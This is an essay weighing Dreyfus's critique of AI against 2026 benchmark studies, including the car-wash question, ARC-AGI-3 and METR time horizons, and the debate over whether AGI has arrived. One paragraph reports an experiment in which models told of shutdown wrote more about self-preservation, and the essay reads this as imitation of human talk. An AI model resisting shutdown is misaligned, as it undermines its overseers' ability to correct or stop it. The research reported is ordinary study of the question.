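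*Generalised Winograd Schema* argues that systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without having human-level intelligence, which is a good reason not to treat 90% as proof of understanding. But whatever the models were doing, it worked on many sentences. That contradicts Bar-Hillel's claim, which Dreyfus endorsed, that a program could get such a sentence right only by a trick that would fail on the next one.

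Researchers designed later tests to be harder to exploit. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. The best model had reached 76.4% by November 2025. In June 2026 Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 81.9%, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The nine people answered only 25 questions each, so their average could easily be five points too high or too low. The best models seem to have caught up with people on this test, but they may not have overtaken them.

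### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 someone asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car cleaned, and posted the results on the social network Mastodon. All four recommended walking, though the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the discussion that followed soon turned to the frame problem. The question bears on that problem because the right answer depends on a fact the question doesn't state.

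The AI company Opper then put the question to 53 models. According to Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026), 11 got it right the first time, and only five got it right ten times out of ten. Opper also asked 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them correctly chose to drive. Most models therefore did worse than most people, but more than a quarter of the people also got it wrong, so Papert's warning about comparing machines with a person who never misses anything still applies.

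Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a way to tell whether a model that answers "drive" has taken the car into account or just tends to recommend driving. They wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a tiny edit. One question might involve a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and its partner a lamp, which isn't. A model is *selective* if its answer changes when the hidden requirement disappears:

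selectivity = P(cautious choice, requirement present) − P(cautious choice, requirement absent).

A model that always makes the cautious choice gets every question of the first kind right, but its selectivity is zero.

| | Cautious choice, requirement present | Cautious choice, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
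| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Only one of the ten models did better than the human raters, and the comparison is biased in the raters' favor because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

A second experiment is more revealing about Dreyfus's argument. The researchers took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a coffee shop, which it makes sense to walk to if it is near. If the models had understood that washing a car requires the car, distance would have made no difference to their answers about the car wash. But in every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and was lower for the car wash by a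 roughly constant amount. Six of the seven recommended walking to the car wash at short distances, and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

Dreyfus held that people's grasp of what they are doing determines which facts matter to them. Someone on the way to wash a car doesn't weigh the need for the car against the pleasantness of a short walk. These models did something like this weighing, treating the need for the car as one more consideration. This is some of the best evidence that Dreyfus identified a real difference between people and programs. It doesn't show that the difference is permanent, because the seven models were fairly small, and the most selective of the larger models matched people.

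### Knowledge that goes missing

The models usually have the knowledge they fail to use. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that make no sense but contain plenty of numbers to calculate with. The requests involve, for example, carrying water in a slotted spoon, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Models failed more often when requests contained more numbers. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but did the task anyway in 44% of cases.

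The researchers selected requests that had already fooled a strong model, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. More importantly, when the researchers asked some of the models about the same facts without the misleading task, those models usually gave the right answer. Adding a simple instruction to the prompt also removed much of the problem without retraining.

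Irrelevant text can have the opposite effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials after a short prompt with instructions for structuring its reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in 0% to 30% of trials.

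This is the relevance problem in a new form. In the 1960s, programs lacked the relevant fact or couldn't find it among thousands of others. The models of early 2026 had the fact and could produce it when asked, but didn't always apply it when it mattered. Dreyfus would have recognised this failure, but he didn't expect that a sentence or two of extra text could fix it. So small an addition wouldn't help much if the models lacked some fundamental capacity for common sense.

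### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Developers have released stronger models since those experiments. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in an image that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

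The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when each had to be right every time, on repeated attempts and on all the variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. A small error rate is enough to explain most of the fall. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right, four independent answers are all right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

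Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas Dreyfus's critique would lead one to expect mistakes about context and purpose. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. This fits his view that recognising varied patterns is hard for machines, but he put that task in the same category as everyday language. The two have turned out to be very different, since machines became capable in language well before perception. Perception is improving too, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant progress on the exam within six months.

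### Relevance without care

Shakeri's paper is the most ambitious attempt to update Dreyfus for neural networks. Shakeri grants that the engineering works and that Dreyfus was partly wrong to doubt it, but thinks the important question now is what the machine is doing when it performs a task.

Shakeri answers that the machine calculates relevance without caring about anything. *Care* is Heidegger's term for the way people are always concerned with what will become of them and the things they value. Heidegger connected this with death, because choices matter when time is limited. In a transformer, a word is relevant if two lists of numbers have a large product. Softmax also puts every kind of importance on one scale, so it leaves no room for things that can't be compared, such as a promise and a sum of money. Shakeri writes, "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care," and concludes that AGI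 is a "category error" that confuses calculation with care.

Some of this has observable consequences. Shakeri writes that AI systems cannot recognise category errors, question whether optimising is appropriate, or challenge their own goals. One example is a medical program that is meant to cut costs and does so by denying care to expensive patients.

That is a fair description of a narrow program with a single number to minimise, but not of language models, which will usually warn about this danger if someone asks them to design such a program. The nonsensical requests that Wu and colleagues wrote are a rough test of whether models can recognise category errors. A system that couldn't do this at all would have scored close to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised more than half of the requests as nonsensical, though the researchers had chosen them to be deceptive.

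Shakeri could reply that developers trained the models to raise objections, so an objection is just more optimised output, and that the model has nothing at stake if it is wrong. Both points may be true, but if a model that doesn't care can object whenever a caring person would, its lack of care doesn't explain any failure to object. Shakeri in fact says the appeal to care isn't meant to compete with the usual technical explanations of why systems fail.

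Shakeri also argues that a program can be 60% confident in one interpretation of an ambiguous situation and 40% in another, but can't recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. A coding agent does commit in one sense when it chooses a design and builds it, and a chatbot can ask which meaning the user intended. But on Shakeri's view, neither takes a risk, because neither has to live with the result.

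Shakeri's best evidence that caring is useful comes from medicine. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has cited patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Shakeri says that even if people need emotion to stop deliberating, a machine without emotion doesn't have to get stuck, because it can simulate emotion's function, which is to cut down the options. That seems right, but it concedes the point that matters most to AGI optimists, who only need machines to perform that function.

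### Hallucination and the lack of a world

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, use Heidegger to explain why models *hallucinate*, or fluently state falsehoods. The usual explanations are gaps in the training data, limits on how much text a model can take in, and imperfect training. They think these explanations are incomplete because a transformer relates words to other words, while people also understand things through time, mood and practical concern, which rule out some continuations before anyone considers them.

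Suppose someone asks a model to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle's philosophy. The two names often appear in texts about the same subjects, so a plausible essay is easy to write. The model may give the right dates if someone asks for them, and still not use them here. Ackermann and Emanuilov predict that mistakes will cluster in the areas where human understanding depends on being in the world:

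| What the model lacks | Predicted mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of time | Impossible sequences of events | Aristotle studies under Galileo |
| Mood | Sudden changes of tone | A melancholy scene turns to the gas bill |
| A practical grasp of things | Absurd uses of objects | Someone with no umbrella reaches for sunscreen in heavy rain |
| A place in history | Beliefs from the wrong time or place | A child in East Berlin learns that capitalism is best |

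This is a real prediction, and much more useful than the general claim that models don't understand. The evidence for it is thin, consisting mainly of seven GPT-4 examples, one for each type of mistake. These can't show that mistakes are more common in these areas than elsewhere. Results from later tests are mixed. The car-wash question and the slotted spoon fit the prediction about objects very well. The coffee mugs and neon signs don't fit any of the categories, though that exam wasn't designed to test mood or a sense of history.

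Ackermann and Emanuilov also told 12 models that they were about to be shut down. Ten wrote more about self-preservation when the prompt included a fictional history of earlier reasoning, and most wrote less about it when told that they had no self or goals. The researchers conclude that the models were reproducing the way people talk about survival, and that nothing mattered to the models themselves. The results are compatible with that conclusion, but they mainly show how strongly the prompt influences the output.

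A larger problem is how Ackermann and Emanuilov explain success. They accept that newer models are less likely to make the mistake about Aristotle, but attribute this to "scaffolding", such as further training and search tools, which they say hides the defect without removing it. If they attribute every failure to the transformer and every success to scaffolding, no result can count against their theory. They suggest avoiding this by testing models before any further training. That would be a fair test of transformers, but Dreyfus's claims were about what computers can do, with any program and any additions.

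They also claim that a transformer can't abstain, because it always has to produce another word. But "I don't know" consists of words too, and a model abstains if training makes those words the most likely ones when it lacks the information. Developers have only partly succeeded in training models to do this, so models still hallucinate, but the transformer's structure doesn't make abstaining impossible.

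Ackermann and Emanuilov are less pessimistic about machines in general than Shakeri is. They propose new designs with built-in constraints on time and cause, and an artificial equivalent of concern that would make some continuations matter more than others. They don't think this requires a biological body. So even Heidegger's followers disagree about whether engineers could build care.

### Would Dreyfus have accepted the new question?

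Shakeri accepts the models' performance but asks what it amounts to, which shifts the question from what machines can do to whether they understand. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes a similar view based on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a student of Heidegger's. On that view, language models lack a world, a tradition and the kind of understanding that people reach in dialogue. Both claims have substance, since someone who confides in a chatbot could care a great deal whether anything matters to the chatbot. But if two systems behave identically in every situation, no test of behaviour can show that only one of them understands.

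Dreyfus would probably have agreed with much of what Shakeri says about care. He had argued that things are significant to people because of their needs and bodies, and he told Collins that full understanding requires bodily engagement. But he wouldn't have accepted Shakeri's view as a restatement of his own argument. In 1965 he set aside whether a robot could be conscious and asked what programs could do. He chose examples such as chess, translation and pattern recognition because people could check the results. He also mocked researchers for the gap between their predictions and their programs, which is fair only if performance counts. Dreyfus used the lack of a body or a sense of relevance to explain why machines would fail, so if they don't fail, it has nothing to explain.

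Optimists often complain that critics change their standard for intelligence after every success. In the optimists' account, critics said that chess required intuition and that conversation required being in the world. Once a computer won at chess and language models became good at conversation, critics decided that these tasks didn't require intelligence after all, and if they always do this, no machine could ever satisfy them.

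The critics reply that their subject was always understanding, and that the tasks were only signs of it. This is true of Searle, who said in 1980 that a program could answer questions perfectly and understand nothing. But Dreyfus in 1965 and Fjelland, who predicted in 2020 that computers could not pass a full Turing test, made claims about performance, and some of those claims were wrong.

Still, rejecting a test after a machine has passed it isn't always a retreat. Levesque thought his sentences would require common sense, but they were easier to exploit than he expected. *The Model Says Walk* found that ordinary scoring overstated the ability of all ten models, because some right answers didn't depend on the fact that made them right. In both cases the critics' suspicion led to a better test. The complaint about moving goalposts is justified only when a critic gives up on tests altogether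 but keeps saying machines can't do something.

### Dreyfus's claims one by one

In this table, "met" means that AI systems now do what Dreyfus said or strongly implied they could not, and "not met" means that they don't.

| Dreyfus's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules and facts can't capture common sense | Not met | Language models succeeded by learning from examples instead |
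| Computers will make only limited progress at games like chess and go | Met | Programs beat the best human players at both |
| Digital computers can't resolve ambiguity as people do in ordinary language | Met | Models easily handle the sentences that he and Bar-Hillel thought would defeat them |
| Computers can't find what is relevant without an endless search or a fixed list | Partly met | Attention needs neither, but striking details can still crowd out an unstated requirement |
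| Computers can't acquire tacit skills | Partly met | They have learned to play go and write well, but robots are still clumsy at housework |
| Neural networks won't generalise as people do | Partly met | They cope with a huge range of new cases, but need far more examples than a child and make some mistakes that few people would |
| Coping in the human world requires something close to a human body and upbringing | Partly met | Models converse, write programs and do mathematics without either, but physical work and unwritten social knowledge are harder for them |
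| Things can be significant only to a being with needs and a life of its own | Not testable by behaviour | A system could pick out what matters to people without anything mattering to it |
| Full understanding requires bodily engagement with the world | Not testable by behaviour | It would become testable only if it implied that some task is out of reach |

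## Has AGI already been achieved?

Computers now do much of what Dreyfus thought they couldn't, and during 2026 several people announced that AGI had arrived. The most careful argument, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February, seven months before the claims that made headlines. It concludes that AI does have human-level intelligence and calls the evidence clear.

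### The same standard for people and machines

They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This requires both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning being good at them. They set no exact threshold, because they think any would be arbitrary, and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

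Their argument is an inference to the best explanation. People don't look inside each other's heads to check for understanding. They notice that someone talks sensibly and solves problems, and intelligence explains this better than anything else does. In passages that Daily Nous quotes, the four researchers say that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates, and that this should apply to machines too. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence:

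1. *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. *Expert level*: gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February they said that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third for AGI, since hardly anyone would meet it.

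AI has since produced results that belong in the third tier, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. In November, systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Success in one subject doesn't establish breadth. But these problems were as new as any, and critics who called language models "stochastic parrots" had argued that the models only recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on new problems.

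### Quick answers to old objections

Chen and colleagues answer other objections briefly. They reply to the complaint that models hallucinate by noting that people also confidently state false memories. A reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which topics they are shaky on, and their mistakes would probably be on those topics, whereas nobody can predict where a language model will go wrong. That unpredictability makes the model harder to work with, but it doesn't make it unintelligent, since people can also be badly mistaken about what they know.

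Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. The reply is that this requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, today's language models have an incomplete world model, since Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 73% of the counterfactual questions in *METER*.

Critics also object that models need far more examples to learn from than children do. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. This answer is convincing if intelligence is what a system can do now, but if it is efficient learning, as Chollet defines it, the slower master is less intelligent.

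They are least convincing on agency. They accept that models don't set their own goals, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner replied that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. The oracle analogy doesn't answer this objection.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* article redefines AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that high scores on fixed tests don't prove such competence because developers can often game the tests. The charge of redefinition is overstated, because the article's definition is close to what Legg and Goertzel had in mind. The disagreement is about evidence, and one way to make progress on it is to test models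 on unfamiliar tasks.

### Imitation and the real thing

The philosopher Edward Feser argues that we can't infer intelligence from performance at all, because simulating intelligence isn't the same as having it. He compares this to a conjuror, who gets no closer to doing real magic by getting better at appearing to do it.

But unlike a conjuror, who only appears to saw his assistant in half, a program that proves a theorem really does prove it, and anyone can check the proof. Feser can answer that the program doesn't understand the theorem, but that is Searle's point about understanding, and a machine without understanding could still do everything a person can.

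Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, prefers to say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law. Salvaggio argues that because engineers built these systems to produce text that looks human, treating such text as a sign of thought is circular. This is a good reason to distrust evidence from conversation. But Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. The objection is strongest where it matters who is speaking, as when someone lonely wants company.

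Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a more precise objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He imagined a table that lists every possible conversation and a good reply to each. A machine that only looked up the replies would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. The intelligence would belong to the people who filled in the table.

Such a table couldn't exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says it doesn't matter, because the example is about what the word "intelligent" means. He is right that good output isn't intelligence by definition, but Chen's argument is about the best explanation of what real machines do, and for them the table's size matters. A model with a trillion weights can't store 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so it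 must work out most of its replies by some method that also succeeds in new cases. Its makers also couldn't have filled in the proof about Navier–Stokes, since nobody knew it.

Maudlin then argues that a machine's history is relevant evidence. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they would be foolish to trust a glance if they knew many people had been making convincing fakes. Similarly, it matters that an AI system did not grow up or go to school, and that a large team of engineers built it. Maudlin denies that considering this history is bias, since it means taking account of all the available information.

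That seems right, and probability theory shows how much difference it can make:

odds after a success = odds before × P(success | intelligent) / P(success | not intelligent).

Suppose that, given a machine's history, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against its being intelligent, and that an intelligent system is ten times as likely as an unintelligent one to pass a certain kind of test. After five independent successes, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour. But if engineers could have prepared an unintelligent system so that it was just as likely to pass, even a thousand successes would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1 against. With such a history, it is therefore important to use tests that nobody could have prepared the machine for.

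Maudlin would still not be satisfied, since he told another reader that outstanding performance could never be enough on its own. He would also want to know how the machine produces its answers. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems, which gives Maudlin some support. This ignorance is a reason to suspend judgement. But Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers, which assumes what he is trying to show, that the models are unintelligent.

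### The "AGI era"

In September executives took up the philosophers' claim that AGI had arrived. That spring Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on the question, according to R&D World. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

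Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang had in mind an app that is briefly popular and then fades, and R&D World reports that he put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. On a later earnings call he described the milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot. In September he gave no definition. Gary Marcus accused him of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

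Both executives have a commercial stake, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI trained it on. This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to ask what they mean by AGI and how they know.

Investors didn't react as if they expected much faster growth. In Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the economist Basil Halperin explains why interest rates are a better indicator than share prices. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer savers higher interest. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. They are far below that, and Astra hardly changed them. But this is evidence about the economic effects investors expect,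 and a machine could be as capable as a person for years before it transformed the economy.

### What the AGI Society found

Goertzel leads the AGI Society, an association of researchers. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published four days after Huang's post, examines both executives' claims and notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It therefore assesses Astra against many tests that researchers have proposed. These include the Turing Test; the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something its designers can't explain; and the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

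For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. On tests OpenAI did run, Astra's scores varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. On AutomationBench, another test for agents, it scored 41.4%.

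The AGI Society also points out that an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra then helped to put it into a form a computer could check. The proof is excellent evidence of what AI can do, but it can't support the claim that Astra is AGI. A system that does mathematics and another that drives a car may have a wide range of abilities between them without either being general.

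Goertzel has a stake in the answer. He expects AGI to come from hybrid designs such as his own, so it would be awkward for him if OpenAI had achieved it first. But anyone can check that Brockman and Huang did not define AGI.

### One model, two scores

Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a test that is harder to prepare for than most. It consists of simple turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps some of the games private and scores models on those.

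ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software around a model that determines which tools it has and what information it retains. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, like a chess player who loses their train of thought after every move and has only a notepad to consult. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories to fit within its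 context limit.

ARC Prize tested both versions with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its train of thought, it did almost equally well however much it reasoned. This suggests that in the standard version it struggled mostly to keep track of what it had worked out, and much less to understand the games.

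The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to doubt the higher score. But the preserved reasoning was Astra's own, and nobody gave it hints. People also remember their reasoning between moves, so the version that preserves Astra's reasoning compares it with people more fairly. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. If ARC Prize is right, Astra's weakness at writing notes for itself counts against Astra.

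The most impressive result is the comparison with people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to continue needing fewer actions, because machines tend to need more trial and error. The result also partly answers Conner, because although Astra didn't choose to play, it had to discover its own goals within each game.

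ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence. He said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

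### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus prefers a list he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who is much more optimistic about AI. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours |
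| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; translate proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check |

They left out physical tasks such as cooking. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. More than one model can be used for the tasks, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks the chance of success is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

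*Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, a post about the September announcement, says that Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks. At least three now have good candidates. Astra learned new games quickly, though they were much simpler than commercial ones. AI systems have translated long proofs into checkable form, although the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. The Navier–Stokes proof may also qualify as a discovery of the required calibre, if the judges accept mathematics. The creative tasks look furthest from being achieved, and judges could disagree about them indefinitely.

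In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. That is true, and it makes the list a one-sided test. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they didn't say that fewer would show its absence. Fewer wouldn't show that, because most adults would manage about four.

The consultancy Forrester says that AGI is already here, by a definition it published in 2025. The first stage of that definition requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most researchers would call a system limited to one domain narrow AI.

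### How long can an agent work alone?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by autonomy and economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects in Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, which have little to do with intelligence. But the definition does draw attention to whether a system can finish a long job without help, which exam-like tests miss.

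The evaluation group METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. METR found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If this continued, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

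These are mostly software tasks, though, and an employee who failed half of their assignments wouldn't keep their job for long. Everyday errands can also need more supervision than you would expect from the horizons. Halperin told Roytburg about asking GPT-5.6, an earlier model, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours.

### A different verdict for each definition

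| AGI is a system that... | Achieved by December 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has broad abilities and is good at them, as people are | Yes | The best models reach expert level in many subjects, and few people do so in more than one |
| Can build a business worth $1 billion | Not shown | Nobody has pointed to a business that an AI built |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No | Much of this work is physical, and agents still fail many long tasks |
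| Matches a well-educated adult in every main cognitive ability | Probably not | Models are still weak at learning and remembering over long periods |
| Can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently | No | Astra matches people at learning simple games, but models need far more text than a child to learn a language |
| Can do eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not yet | Only a few have strong candidates |
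| Produces its answers in roughly the way people do | No | Models learn and work very differently, however well they perform |

*Turing cycles*, a short reply to the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so that AGI has been achieved in one sense and not in another. The table supports this, but some of the definitions are better than others. Building a billion-dollar business is a weak test because it might take only one good idea and some luck. The last definition would exclude a machine that could do everything people do, so it poorly fits a term that has usually referred to capability.

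Most people in the dispute define AGI as a system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can. By that definition, AGI has not quite been achieved as of December 2026. The best systems outperform most people at most tasks that take a few hours and can be described in writing. But much mental work consists of getting better at a particular job over months, and models that stop learning after training can do this only with the help of notes. Chen and colleagues could reply that people with severe amnesia are still generally intelligent. That is true, but there are too many cognitive tasks they can't do for them to meet this definition.

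### When the others expect it

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks AGI is still to come, but he has been predicting earlier dates. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and in the autumn he said 2028 or 2029. He also admitted that he had used some urgent language partly to get governments and economists to take the subject seriously. Goertzel's predicted dates fall in much the same period.

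The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has become less clear. In 2025 he said he would be very surprised if no models could do things people can't by 2030. In 2026 he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, predicted in August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that in April 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025.

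Hassabis, Altman and Musk all run companies that raise money or sell products on the promise of more capable AI. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and he has bet money on the outcome. A survey of researchers depends less on any one person's interests, though many researchers work for the same companies.

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The median date was 2047, as mentioned earlier, and respondents gave a 10% chance that it would happen by 2027. "Every task" includes physical work, which most definitions of AGI don't require, so someone who expected AGI in 2030 could consistently have answered 2047.

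In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Unlike the other survey's question, this one was about method and gave no date. Both surveys took place before OpenAI released GPT-5, so they don't measure how the mathematical results of 2026 have changed researchers' views.

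A survey that Halperin helped run asked about economic growth instead. Roytburg reports that most respondents, from the public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. That would be a large effect for a single technology, but far less than the 5% or 10% growth that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have talked about.
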